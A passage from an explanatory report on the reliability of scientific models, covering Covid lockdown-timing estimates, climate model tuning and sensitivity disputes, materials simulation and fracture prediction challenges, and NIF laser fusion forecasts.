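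The Inquiry's secretary accepted in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that "established" was "too definitive" and promised stronger checks on statistics in future summaries. He pointed out that the main report said a week's difference "could have" saved 23,000 lives, and that its conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model. He also said the paper had not made clear that its comparison case allowed for the voluntary measures. The regulator had also acknowledged that the paper did not say so explicitly. This explains the mistake, but the summary still attaches the number to the wrong policy.

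Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that the academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson went further, calling such scenarios "what ifs" rather than predictions and objecting that the modelling was not a peer-reviewed, replicated study in a journal. The paper by Knock and colleagues did appear in a journal, *Science Translational Medicine*. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* applies a simpler calculation to reported cases and estimates about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June if the measures had started a week earlier. Both studies found that an earlier start would have prevented many deaths. But 34,000 lies just outside the range implied by Knock and colleagues, even though it covers a shorter period, so the choice of model adds uncertainty that one model's interval does not include.

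Comparing regions tests the effect of lockdown timing with less reliance on an assumed alternative. Knock and colleagues estimated that the epidemic began about two weeks earlier in London and the South East than elsewhere, so the same lockdown came at a later stage of the epidemic there. By December 2020, about 22% of Londoners had caught the virus, compared with about 8% of people in the South West. London also had more first-wave deaths per head than England as a whole, despite its younger population. This pattern supports the Inquiry's conclusion that a week mattered, but not a figure as exact as 23,000, because there are only seven regions and London differs from the South West in many ways besides timing.

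## Using climate models to set policy

Within a few months, health officials could compare the pandemic projections with what had happened. A government setting an emissions target has to wait decades to learn whether its climate projection was right, and much of the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime will still be in the air.

### What a climate model solves

A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes and moves forward in short time steps. In each box it applies the conservation of mass, momentum, energy and water, and calculates how sunlight and heat radiation pass through the air. These laws are well established, but the boxes are much larger than most clouds. In CAM6, the atmospheric part of a leading American model, they are about 100 km from north to south and up to 140 km from east to west, in 32 layers. *Understanding Perturbed Parameter Ensemble Sensitivities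 Using A Contrastive Learning Approach* (Fan, Gagne and colleagues, 2026) explains that modellers have to represent clouds and other small processes with simplified formulas, whose parameters are uncertain.

One parameter in CAM6 is the size at which ice crystals in a cloud start to turn into snow. The standard value is 0.5 mm, but experts consider anything from 0.05 to 1 mm plausible. Another parameter scales how fast ice falls, and its plausible range is from a fifth to five times the standard value. Clouds both reflect sunlight and trap heat, so a modest error in their simulated response to warming can change the projected temperature a good deal. Modellers also can't refine the grid until the answer settles, as the engineers did for the plate, because the cloud formulas represent processes too small for the grid to capture and need adjusting whenever the grid boxes shrink.

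No laboratory can reproduce the future climate, and nobody can check a projection for 2090 until 2090. By then the air may contain far more carbon dioxide than at any time since measurements began, which would take the models beyond the conditions in which they have been tested. Scientists therefore rely on indirect evidence. They check whether models reproduce the present climate and the warming so far, and they compare old projections with what happened. They also check the physics. For example, a model should cool the upper atmosphere while warming the surface when carbon dioxide increases, but not when the sun brightens.

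### Tuning

A climate model's ability to reproduce past warming is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it may seem, because modellers adjust uncertain parameters, traditionally by hand, until the model behaves realistically. According to *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), most models are directly or indirectly tuned to match the observed temperature record and Earth's energy imbalance, which is the sunlight the planet absorbs minus the heat it radiates to space. Agreement with past observations of these two quantities is therefore largely a result of tuning.

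Tuned models can also match past warming for the wrong reasons. Burning coal and oil releases aerosols, tiny particles that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and changing clouds. Estimates of their present cooling effect range from 0.6 to 1.6 W/m². Suppose greenhouse gases add 3 W/m² of heating. One model has 0.6 W/m² of aerosol cooling and warms by 0.5 K for each remaining W/m², while another has 1.4 W/m² of cooling and warms by 0.75 K for each remaining W/m². Both give 1.2 K of warming so far. If greenhouse heating later reaches 4 W/m² and the aerosols are gone, the first model gives 2 K of warming and the second gives 3 K. Past warming alone can't show which model is right, just as the plate's 84 K could be explained by either a weak air flow or a hot neighbouring part.

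Modellers explore such choices systematically by running one model many times with different parameter values, called a perturbed-parameter ensemble. Fan and colleagues compared two of these ensembles, each with 100 runs of CAM6 and 34 varied parameters. The two ensembles used the same parameter values but different formulas for how cloud droplets become rain. By the measure that their neural network learned, both ensembles differed more from satellite observations than from each other. Neither the parameter changes nor the new rain formula eliminated the difference from observations, so part of the error probably lies elsewhere in the model's structure.

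Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models*, tried to keep such structural errors from distorting the parameters. Using the 100 runs with the machine-learned rain formula, they fitted an emulator for each target, such as the heat that clouds trap in one band of latitude, to predict it from the two parameters that mattered most. They then used history matching to screen a million parameter combinations against satellite measurements, with a cut-off of about two standard deviations. When no combination satisfied every target, even after a much denser search, they took this as a sign of structural error and dropped the targets that caused the conflict.

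The first round cut the plausible region of parameter values to 0.29% of its original volume. The second produced a version with smaller typical errors than standard CAM6 in every scored field. Its global averages were not always closer to the observations, because the standard model is too high at some latitudes and too low at others, and those errors partly cancel.

Many teams instead keep every target and widen the tolerance to allow for model discrepancy. Yang and colleagues tested this by accepting predictions within 2.5 standard deviations and keeping some targets they would otherwise have dropped. One of these, rainfall over a narrow strip of the Southern Ocean, by itself allowed only a narrow range for the size at which the model turns ice into snow. The simulated heat trapped by clouds at 30–50° north then moved further from the measurements.

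Dropping observations that a model matches poorly can make the model look better than it is, so a team that does this should publish a list of what it dropped. The list also shows developers where the physics is wrong. Yang and colleagues left out cloud cover from the start because CAM has long simulated it badly, and they treated the satellite measurements as exact. Each of their runs covered three years with prescribed sea temperatures. A better match to today's clouds under those conditions is only weak evidence about how clouds will respond to warming.

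### How old projections turned out

Old projections are better evidence of a model's accuracy than its fit to past temperatures, because nobody could tune a model to temperatures that had not happened yet. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed, and 10 were consistent with it. Some of the others missed because modellers had guessed wrongly about future emissions and other drivers of climate, not because the models were wrong. When the paper accounted for the actual drivers by comparing warming per unit of extra heating instead of warming per decade, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

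The agreement between past projections and observed warming is the best evidence that models get the overall rate of warming about right, but some of the projections came from related models, so the 17 are not independent tests. Natural ups and downs also make the observed trend uncertain, which makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent with it. Global average temperature is one of the easier things to predict, and a model that gets it right may still be wrong about rainfall in a particular country.

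RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, which climate scientists update every year, extends the check to the start of 2026. In 1988 James Hansen's team at NASA published projections for three scenarios. The middle one projected warming of 0.29 °C per decade from 1984, about a quarter faster than the observed 0.23 °C, partly because the team assumed faster growth in some greenhouse gases than occurred. The models of about 2011 match the long-term trend well, but some of the newest models warm too fast.

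The record heat of 2023 and 2024 led some researchers to say that standard models could not explain it. Mann, Steinman and colleagues (2026) disagree in *2024 global temperature record is consistent with model-predicted warming*. They scaled the models' average warming to fit the observations up to 2022, added 40,000 random sequences of natural variation, and counted how often the simulated 2024 temperature was at least as high as the observed one. This happened about 12% of the time, with a range of 4% to 19% depending on the data and models. Human-caused warming plus an El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, is therefore enough to explain the record. Another team had called the jump in sea temperatures a one-in-512-year event. That is a different quantity from the 2024 global temperature, and Mann and colleagues also criticise how that team separated natural variation from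 human-caused warming.

### Trends that models get wrong

The most worrying mismatch between models and observations is in Earth's energy imbalance. Carbon Brief's *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming* puts its average at 0.79 W/m² over 2006–18 and 1.12 W/m² over 2013–25. Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, reports that the imbalance is now almost double what models predicted. The likely cause, according to Eos, is that Earth is reflecting less sunlight, which models may have missed because they mishandle aerosols or the pattern of sea temperatures. In *Die Beschleunigung*, von Brackel (2026) describes the cloud scientist Bjorn Stevens telling colleagues that something about the numbers must be wrong. But a measurement fault looks unlikely to explain the whole increase, since Gyuleva and colleagues note that ocean floats, which measure the heat independently,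 show a very similar rise.

Models also tend to show the eastern tropical Pacific warming in recent decades, while the real ocean there has cooled. Cool water there affects clouds and slows warming worldwide, which climate scientists call the pattern effect. If the cooling is a natural swing that later reverses, projections based on the warming so far will be too low.

A smaller mismatch followed the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, when models simulated much more cooling than occurred. Mann and colleagues think an El Niño developing at the time probably offset much of the cooling.

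### Many models, some of them too hot

Research centres around the world run their models under the same conditions and pool the results in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, whose sixth round is called CMIP6. The models are not a random sample of possible models, so the spread of their results can't simply be treated as a probability distribution. Centres borrow code from one another and submit several versions of the same model. Nobody chose the models to cover the full range of plausible physics, and a fault they all share doesn't show up in the spread.

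Researchers usually compare climate models by their transient climate response, which is the rise in global temperature when carbon dioxide increases by 1% a year until it doubles, after about 70 years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, puts the response at 1.8 K, with a 90% range of 1.2 to 2.4 K. At least six of the 31 CMIP6 models in one recent study are above that range, so averaging all the models gives more warming than the IPCC's assessment.

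RealClimate handles this by also showing the average of only the models whose response is between 1.4 and 2.2 K. Mann and colleagues object that the choice of cut-off is subjective and could introduce a bias. Their results support this a little, since fitting the observations meant shrinking the warming of the full set by about 2% on average but stretching that of the screened set by about 6%. Another option is to weight the models instead of discarding any. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) weights 37 models by how well they match observed temperatures, and obtains somewhat higher warming and a narrower range than some current methods.

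### Narrowing the range with observed warming

*Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) estimates the transient climate response using a method called an emergent constraint. For 31 models, the researchers plotted warming since about 1980 against transient climate response. Models that warmed more generally have a higher response, so the researchers drew a straight line through the points and read off the response at the real world's warming. Their estimate was 1.81 K, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33 K.

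The range is so wide because models that warmed by similar amounts in the past can have very different transient responses. NorESM2-MM warmed by 0.83 K between 1975–85 and 2014–24, and CNRM-CM6-1-HR by 0.84 K, yet their transient responses are 1.33 K and 2.48 K. Measurements of past warming alone cannot distinguish between them. Most of the uncertainty comes from this scatter among models, so a few more years of data will not narrow the range much. Adding 2020–24, which included two record years, raised the estimate only from 1.76 to 1.81 K.

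Boardman and colleagues applied the same method to warming around 2090, relative to 1850–1900. The table compares their results with the raw CMIP6 ranges that the IPCC reported:

| Emissions path | Raw models | After the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.0 °C (1.3–2.8) | 1.7 °C (1.1–2.3) |
| Intermediate, close to current policies | 2.9 °C (2.1–4.0) | 2.7 °C (1.8–3.5) |
| High | 3.9 °C (2.8–5.5) | 3.7 °C (2.6–4.7) |
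| Very high | 4.8 °C (3.6–6.5) | 4.2 °C (3.0–5.5) |

They conclude that the recent records do not justify raising the estimates, and that keeping warming below 2 °C is difficult but still possible.

### The case for more warming

In March 2026 Gyuleva and colleagues posted a study with a different answer, later published in *Earth's Future*. They put the transient response at 1.9 to 2.6 K and say that it is getting harder to exclude the hot models entirely. When newspapers reported the study in August, Aris (2026) went further, writing in *The world is on track to warm 25% more* that the models scientists had discarded for running too hot were right.

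Gyuleva and colleagues made two changes to the usual method. They used each year's map of surface temperatures to estimate how much natural swings had warmed or cooled the planet, and subtracted that effect. They also added satellite measurements of radiation. In models with a high response, the planet absorbs more sunlight as it warms, because clouds and ice shrink, and it also radiates more heat. The extra sunlight and the extra heat loss largely cancel, so models with high and low responses have similar total imbalances but very different splits between sunlight and heat. As far as Gyuleva and colleagues know, nobody systematically tunes models to that split, which makes it a fairer test than temperature.

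| Observations used | Period | Best estimate of the response |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature as measured | 1981–2024 | 1.7 K |
| Temperature with natural swings removed | 1981–2024 | 1.8 K |
| Temperature with natural swings removed | 2001–2024 | 2.0 K |
| Split between sunlight and heat radiation | 2001–2024 | 2.4 K |

The second row almost exactly matches Boardman and colleagues' result. The two teams therefore agree about what four decades of temperatures imply, but differ over how much weight to give the past 24 years and the satellite data.

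There are good reasons for caution about both. Gyuleva and colleagues accept that natural variation could explain the difference between the second and third rows, and their conference abstract describes estimates from shorter recent trends as much more uncertain. With the longer temperature record, the top of their range would be 2.3 K instead of 2.6 K. The satellite estimate relies on a relationship between models, which may not hold in reality if all the models share a fault. They probably do, since none matched both the temperature trend since 1981 and the radiation trend since 2001, although one family of models matched both trends when the team used 2001–2024 for each. The measure of the split also largely ignores the total imbalance, which models have underpredicted.

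Another weakness is that the study combined the evidence by taking the overlap of the temperature and radiation ranges. The overlap of two 90% ranges is not itself a 90% range, and it narrows as the two estimates move apart, so the result looks more precise when the evidence conflicts more. The reported best estimate of 2.25 K is the midpoint of this overlap, and the headline figure of 25% is the amount by which it exceeds the IPCC's 1.8 K.

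Even so, the study has exposed a problem with relying on temperature alone. Models have been tuned to observed temperatures, which the pattern effect may have held down. Gyuleva and colleagues found that earlier estimates using temperatures only up to 2014 were about 0.3 K too low. Other research on the radiation data also suggests higher sensitivity. CICERO's *observed trend in earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* compares 37 models with the satellite trends and finds that the least sensitive ones reproduce them less well. This is better evidence against low sensitivity than for any particular high value.

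Outside scientists were interested but not fully persuaded. Drew Shindell of Duke University welcomed the removal of natural variability but was not yet convinced that radiation trends are a good way to judge models. Gyuleva said the results "need to be confirmed by more evidence from different sources". For now, 1.8 K is a defensible central estimate, but planners should not rule out 2.6 K.

### What policy can rest on

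This dispute does not affect the ranking of the emissions paths, because more emissions lead to more warming in every model. The gap of 2 °C between the low and high paths would grow if the climate were more sensitive. The case for cutting emissions therefore doesn't need an exact figure, but a promise that a particular policy will hold warming to a particular temperature does. Under current policies, the range of projected warming is nearly 2 °C wide.

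The next few years are also fairly predictable. Human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27 °C a decade, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026). At that rate it will pass 1.5 °C around 2030. Boardman and colleagues' central estimates for 2030 are 1.4 or 1.5 °C on all four paths, which looks slightly low, but the warming expected from the current trend is well within their range. Cities can therefore start preparing for the 2030s now without knowing which path the world will take.

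The dispute matters most for the 2 °C limit. Aris multiplied a projection of 2.6 °C by 2100 by 1.25 and got 3.25 °C. But thermometers have already measured about 1.4 °C of that warming. If only the remaining 1.2 °C grows by a quarter, the total is about 2.9 °C, or somewhat more if cleaner air reveals warming that aerosols have been masking. On the low path, multiplying all the warming by 1.25 gives a central estimate of 2.1 °C, above the limit, while multiplying only the remaining warming gives 1.8 °C, below it. Even without any increase, Boardman and colleagues' range implies roughly a one-in-five chance of passing 2 °C on the low path, assuming a normal distribution.

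Governments also use carbon budgets, which are the emissions still allowed before warming reaches a limit. If each tonne of carbon dioxide causes 25% more warming, the remaining budget for any limit shrinks by a fifth, ignoring other gases. A government that wants a good chance of meeting its target should use the higher estimate of warming per tonne to set its budget, because it can relax a strict budget later but can't easily remove carbon dioxide from the air.

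People who build sea walls, reservoirs and other things that must not fail should also look at the upper end of the range. A hot model is useful to them as a stress test, even if its warming is unlikely. They should expect a long wait before the rate at which Earth gains heat starts to fall. *Constraints on climate change stabilization based on observations of Earth's energy imbalance* finds that this is very unlikely to happen before the early 2040s, even with low emissions. That is more than ten years later than the raw models project.

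The cheapest way to settle the dispute is to keep measuring. Gyuleva and colleagues expect a longer temperature record to show whether the faster warming of recent years is real. But Eos reports that several of the satellites that measure Earth's energy imbalance are due to be decommissioned, and *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* warns that funding decisions threaten both the satellite and the ocean measurements.

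## Predicting the properties of materials

Engineers can test a new alloy directly, for example by pulling a sample until it breaks, whereas nobody can run an experiment on the future climate. Simulation is still attractive because testing is slow. Wan, Sinclair and Coveney (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in classical molecular dynamics*, write that a new material usually takes about 20 years and many billions of dollars to get from concept to real-world use. Simulations could rule out poor candidates, leaving laboratories fewer to make and test.

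Materials researchers simulate at several scales and use results from smaller scales in simulations at larger ones. Quantum calculations give the energies and forces in groups of up to a few hundred atoms. Molecular dynamics uses simplified versions of those forces to follow thousands or millions of atoms for up to a few microseconds. Finite element programs treat the material as continuous and take its stiffness and strength as inputs.

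Errors also pass from small-scale models to larger-scale ones. Suppose the engineers simulate a new material for a bracket that holds the heated plate. The quantum calculation overestimates the material's stiffness by 4%, the simplified forces add another 5%, and the atomic simulation adds 6% because it contains no tiny pores. The stiffness passed to the finite element program is then 16% too high, so the program predicts about 14% too little bending, however fine its mesh. An analyst who assumed that the three errors were independent would have allowed for a combined stiffness error of only about 9%. Coveney and colleagues call uncertainty quantification for linked models a research frontier, partly because it often means changing the codes.

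### Electrons

The forces that hold a solid together come from its electrons. Quantum mechanics describes these electrons with a wave function, which depends on all their positions at once. A silicon atom has 14 electrons, so its wave function has 42 coordinates, and a table with ten values of each would need 10⁴² entries. Density functional theory works instead with the electron density, which has only three coordinates however many electrons there are. The theory is exact in principle, but nobody knows the exact formula for one part of the energy, called exchange and correlation, so physicists use approximations such as the popular PBE.

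Codes that use the same physical approximation should give the same answer, but for years they did not. Published predictions of the width of silicon's repeating cube of atoms, all made with the PBE approximation, differed from each other by 0.05 Å (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre), about as much as they differed from the measured width.

In 2016, Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues, in *Reproducibility in density-functional theory calculations of solids*, compared 15 codes, using 40 variants of the method, on crystals of 71 elements. For each crystal they calculated how the energy E changes as the volume V varies by up to 6% either way. The lowest point of the curve gives the crystal's natural volume, and the curvature there gives its resistance to squeezing. After lining up the lowest points, they measured the difference between codes a and b as

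Δ = √⟨[Eₐ(V) − E_b(V)]²⟩

where the brackets mean an average over the range of volumes.

The most rigorous codes, which treat every electron explicitly, differed by at most 1 meV (a thousandth of an electronvolt) per atom, which corresponds to average differences of 0.38% in volume and 4% in resistance to squeezing. Two good sets of measurements on copper, silver and gold also differ by about 1 meV per atom. Many faster codes replace the inner electrons with a smooth approximation called a pseudopotential. Codes using recent pseudopotentials agreed about as closely, but those using some older ones agreed much less closely.

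For silicon, the recent codes agree to within 0.01 Å on a unit cell width of about 5.47 Å, but the measured width is about 5.43 Å. The difference comes from the PBE approximation, so comparing codes that all use PBE cannot reveal it. Lejaeghere and colleagues write that their result "underpins the validity" of recent calculations of this kind, but it supports only the verification of those calculations, not the validation of PBE.

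Bosoni, Beal and colleagues (2023), in *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations*, state this distinction and leave validation out of their study. They extended the comparison to 960 crystals, with four pure structures and six oxides for each of 96 elements. Two codes that treat every electron gave volumes within 0.1% of each other for 93% of the crystals, and the largest difference was 0.65%. The two codes share the same basic numerical method, so this comparison is less independent than the earlier one of 15 codes. The team then used the average of the two codes' results to check and improve nine faster approaches.

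Two codes can agree very closely and still share a numerical error. Both codes sampled the electrons' possible wavelengths on the same grid. A finer grid changed the volume by less than 0.07% for nearly all the crystals, but by 3.7% for one rubidium oxide, about ten times the difference between the codes. Bosoni and colleagues fixed such settings on purpose, because they wanted to compare codes rather than predict real crystals. They also treated every crystal as non-magnetic, including iron, and most of the structures are not stable in nature. Using the data set's volumes as predictions is therefore outside its context of use.

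### Atoms

Molecular dynamics calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms forward by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), and repeats this millions of times. The motion is chaotic, so two runs whose starting velocities differ very slightly soon follow completely different paths. Rounding in the computer has the same effect. Each run is therefore a single random draw, and analysts need an ensemble of runs, called replicas.

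Wan and colleagues describe a study of the stiffness of an epoxy resin, with 300 replicas for each size of simulated block. The average was 3.4 GPa and the standard deviation 1.9 GPa. If the results follow a bell curve, a single run has only about a 14% chance of landing within 10% of the average, and about one run in 27 would give a physically meaningless negative stiffness. With all 300 replicas, the standard error of the average is 0.11 GPa. The researchers needed all 300 replicas to see that blocks smaller than 4 nm were artificially stiff.

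Single runs can also produce false trends. Another group had reported that the simulated properties of haemoglobin changed steadily with the size of the surrounding box of water. Wan and colleagues attribute this to random differences between runs. They also simulated the stretching of plain epoxy, epoxy with graphene and epoxy with a defect, six times each. Individual runs varied, but the three materials behaved similarly on average, so comparing one run of each could have led to the wrong conclusion that graphene made a difference.

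The outputs often do not follow a bell curve. The distance that a flake of graphene slides over graphite seems to follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, with a skewness of 1.4 (a bell curve has zero). About 58% of runs in such a distribution fall below the average. The usual range of two standard deviations either side of the average is also unsuitable, because about 4.4% of runs lie above it, nearly twice as many as in a bell curve, and practically none lie below it. The bootstrap does not assume a shape for the distribution. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the existing results, allowing repeats, calculates its average, and does this at least 10,000 times. The spread of those averages gives the error bar.

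The number of replicas needed depends on the property. Wan and colleagues report 40 for the sliding flakes, which gave errors comparable with those of the experiments, and 350 for the time an overheated metal takes to melt. They suggest adding replicas until one more makes no significant difference, but this can mean stopping too early. With 25 replicas of the epoxy, a 26th would typically move the average by about 0.07 GPa, while the average would still have a standard error of 0.38 GPa. It is safer to decide what standard error is acceptable for the decision and calculate the number of replicas from that. A standard error of 5% of the stiffness, or 0.17 GPa, requires about 125 replicas.

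Running more replicas does not correct errors in the force field, the set of formulas for the forces between atoms. One common, simple type of force field underestimates the friction between layered materials such as graphene, and a thousand replicas would give a more precise estimate that was still too low. Vassaux, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Ensembles Are Required to Handle Aleatoric and Parametric Uncertainty*, therefore varied a simulation's input parameters as well as its random seeds, and found that both contributed to the uncertainty. Their example was a drug binding to a protein, but the same procedure would suit a polymer.

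### Machine-learned forces

Many researchers now replace the force field's formulas with a machine-learned potential. They run density functional theory on many small groups of atoms and train a model, often a neural network, to predict the energy and forces from the positions of each atom's neighbours. The model runs far faster than the quantum calculation and can handle far more atoms. Like the surrogates for solvers described earlier, it reproduces the errors of the calculations it was trained on. A potential that matched PBE exactly would still make silicon's repeating cube 0.04 Å too wide.

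Researchers usually test a potential on quantum calculations held out from training. Those calculations mostly resemble the training data, so a small average error is weak evidence that the potential will be accurate in a real simulation, where atoms can move into arrangements unlike any it was trained on. A force error there can push the atoms even further from the training data, where the next force prediction is less accurate. General-purpose potentials trained mainly on undisturbed crystals tend to underestimate forces at surfaces and around defects. Materials usually start to break at such places, so a potential that predicts stiffness very well can still predict strength poorly.

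*Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry*, a 2026 review, covers several ways to estimate the uncertainty of machine-learned predictions for molecules, including ensembles, Bayesian inference and measures based on the model's internal representation of a molecule. In an ensemble, researchers train several networks and treat differences between their predictions as a warning. This works when the predictions differ outside the training data, but networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. Researchers can also measure how far a new arrangement of atoms lies from the training examples. A large distance shows that the model is extrapolating but not how large its error is.

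Researchers can act on a warning of high uncertainty, whichever method produces it. Wan and colleagues describe work in which a Gaussian process flags calculations whose uncertainty exceeds a limit, so that researchers can redo them with a more accurate method and add the results to the data. The most direct check of an interatomic potential is to run the quantum calculation on snapshots from the simulation, including any in which a crack is opening.

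The uncertainty from the potential also needs to be estimated separately from the variation between runs caused by chaos. If five networks give average stiffnesses from 3.0 to 3.8 GPa, running each one a thousand times would determine the five averages precisely but would not reduce the differences between them. An analyst who pooled all the runs and divided their standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs would report a tiny error bar that ignored those differences.

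### The Sandia Fracture Challenges

Sandia National Laboratories has run a series of blind prediction tests at the scale of parts. Its staff design a metal specimen in a shape nobody has studied and give volunteer teams data on the metal for their predictions.

In 2012, 13 teams predicted how a notched steel plate with three holes would tear. The real plates tore along two different paths. All the teams predicted one of the two, but few correctly predicted the amount of opening at the first crack. Which path a plate took seemed to depend on small errors in where the machinists had cut the notch and holes, most of them larger than the permitted 0.05 mm. No team had varied the dimensions in its blind prediction, and none did a mesh convergence study.

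Kramer, Boyce and colleagues (2019), in *The third Sandia fracture challenge*, report the results of 21 teams that predicted the failure of a 3D-printed stainless steel bar with internal channels and a cavity. The teams had tests of simpler bars from the same printing run and scans of the specimens. The table compares their first predictions of the load on the bar, at four amounts of stretch, with the average measurement:

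| Stretch | Measured load | Range of predictions | Teams within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mm | 7.88 kN | 7.47–9.38 kN | 19 of 21 |
| 0.50 mm | 8.16 kN | 4.76–9.95 kN | 17 of 21 |
| 0.75 mm | 8.20 kN | 0.58–9.45 kN | 11 of 20 |
| 1.00 mm | 6.54 kN | 0.03–8.96 kN | 1 of 20 |

All the teams predicted where the bar would fail, and most predicted the peak load to within 5%. Their predictions diverged once the metal began to tear. At 1.00 mm, some teams predicted that the bar would already have broken, while others predicted that it would carry more than its actual peak load. Only one team was within 10% at that point, and its prediction had been 12% too low at 0.75 mm, so its success was partly luck. Two other teams stayed within the scatter of the tests at all four points.

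Most teams erred on the safe side by predicting damage too early, but nobody could have relied on that. Five of the 20 predictions at 1.00 mm were too high, one of them by 37%.

The teams' uncertainty estimates were also poor. Ten teams gave both the 20th and 80th percentiles of the specimens' load at 1.00 mm. Only three of those ranges contained the measured value, and those three were each about five times as wide as the real scatter. One team's range was only 7.741 to 7.758 kN, and it was 1.2 kN too high.

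A better type of model did not guarantee a better prediction. Seven teams used a model that lets the metal's strength differ with direction and calibrated it on all three kinds of test bar. These seven included the two best-performing teams, but also two that predicted almost no load at 1.00 mm.

Brittle materials may be easier to predict. In the Damage Mechanics Challenge, *Calibration and Validation of a Phase-Field Model of Brittle Fracture* (2024) reports blind predictions that were 2.5% too low for the peak force and 13% too high for the displacement at that force. *Damage Mechanics Challenge* (2024), by another team, reports predictions of force and crack path that were close to the results of four repeated tests. Both papers are by entrants reporting their own results, so they show what is possible rather than what a typical team would achieve.

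### What an engineer can certify

An engineer can reasonably use density functional theory to estimate the density and stiffness of a simple crystal if someone has measured the approximation's typical error on similar crystals. Even a rough simulation is useful for choosing which of a hundred candidate materials to make, provided a laboratory then tests those it selects. However, a good candidate that the simulation wrongly rejects may never be tested.

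For a ductile metal part, the third challenge supports predicting where the part will fail and its peak load, with a margin of more than 5% on the load because some teams missed it by more than that. It does not support predicting how far the part will stretch before breaking or how much energy it will absorb, which designers of crash structures need to know. No one can yet calculate the fracture resistance of a structural metal from its electrons alone, because that resistance depends on pores, grains and impurities that a quantum calculation of a few hundred atoms leaves out.

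Even the successful teams needed tests of the same metal from the same printing run. They used simulations to extend the results from simple bars to a complicated shape, which aviation rules allow for a method with a good track record. Because teams with similar models got such different answers, the track record has to belong to the whole procedure, including the calibration and the people who do it, rather than to the software. A manufacturer could build such a record by predicting how each new part will behave before testing it, and a regulator could then approve the procedure for similar parts in the same material. This would not work for the walls of a fusion power plant, because no existing machine can reproduce the damage they will sustain.

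## Predicting fusion experiments and reactors

Fusion researchers want to generate electricity from the energy released when light atomic nuclei join, as they do in the sun. Their usual fuel is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. A large fusion machine takes billions of dollars and many years to build, and it is meant to reach conditions that no earlier machine reached. Designers therefore almost always have to use their codes outside the domain of validation. The two main approaches to fusion are crushing a tiny capsule of fuel with lasers and holding a hot, electrically charged gas called a plasma in a magnetic field.

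### Why codes overpredicted laser fusion

At the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which blast away the outside of a fuel capsule no bigger than a small pea. The rest of the capsule flies inwards and squeezes the fuel. If the centre stays hot and dense enough for long enough, reactions there heat the surrounding fuel and the burn spreads. A shot counts as ignition when it releases more fusion energy than the laser delivered.

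NIF's first campaign aimed at ignition ended in 2012 without achieving it. *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015) reports that even detailed simulations run after the shots with the HYDRA code gave yields three to ten times too high. A 2012 review for the US Department of Energy found no systematic fault in the laser, but the targets had not behaved as the codes predicted.

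Researchers later identified three main causes. The X-rays pushed unevenly, the thin plastic membrane that held the capsule disturbed the implosion, and capsule material mixed into the hot centre. Slides by Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, reproduce part of a 2016 paper by Clark and colleagues, who simulated one shot from March 2012 with different flaws included:

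| Flaws in the simulation | Simulated yield divided by measured yield |
|---|---|
| None | 79 |
| Rough capsule surface only | About 16 |
| Uneven X-rays only | 9 |
| Membrane only | 5 |
| All of these, in two dimensions | 2.6 |
| All of these, in three dimensions | 1.4 |

Simulated separately, the flaws cut the yield by factors of about 5, 8 and 15, which multiply to 600, but together they cut it by a factor of only about 50. An analyst therefore can't estimate their joint effect from separate runs. The combined simulation in the last row was also run by people who already knew the experimental result. It shows that these flaws are enough to explain the shortfall, but not that the code could predict a new design.

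Forecasts of the laser energy needed for ignition were first too low and then too high. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) reports that an early prediction was 1 megajoule (MJ) and that estimates had risen to 5 to 10 MJ by mid-2022. That December, NIF achieved ignition with 2.05 MJ.

The codes still need corrections. Farmer, Swadling and colleagues report in *Modeling Lessons from the Build-A-Hohlraum Campaign* that simulations put the peak of the reactions about 400 picoseconds too early. Modellers compensate by removing roughly 20% of the laser energy from the simulations, a tuned correction they do not expect to hold at other scales.

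### The forecast for the ignition shot

In August 2021 a shot with 1.9 MJ of laser energy produced 1.35 MJ, and attempts to repeat it showed how much small differences between capsules and laser pulses changed the yield. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs NIF, used these shots to forecast a new design with a thicker capsule and a 2.05 MJ laser pulse. Kustowski and colleagues' slides and an abstract by Kruse, Kur and colleagues, *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations*, describe the method:

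1. The team ran about 30,000 HYDRA simulations of the 2021 design, varying eight inputs that describe what can go wrong, such as uneven X-rays and mixing.
2. It trained a neural network to imitate these runs and predict seven measurable outputs, including the neutron yield. The next step needs about a million evaluations, far too many for HYDRA.
3. For each past shot, Bayesian inference found the combinations of inputs that would reproduce the measurements.
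4. The team combined these results into a distribution describing how the inputs vary from shot to shot.
5. It ran a few dozen simulations of the new design and used them to adapt the network to it.
6. It fed the distribution through the adapted network and calculated the probability that more energy would come out than the laser put in.

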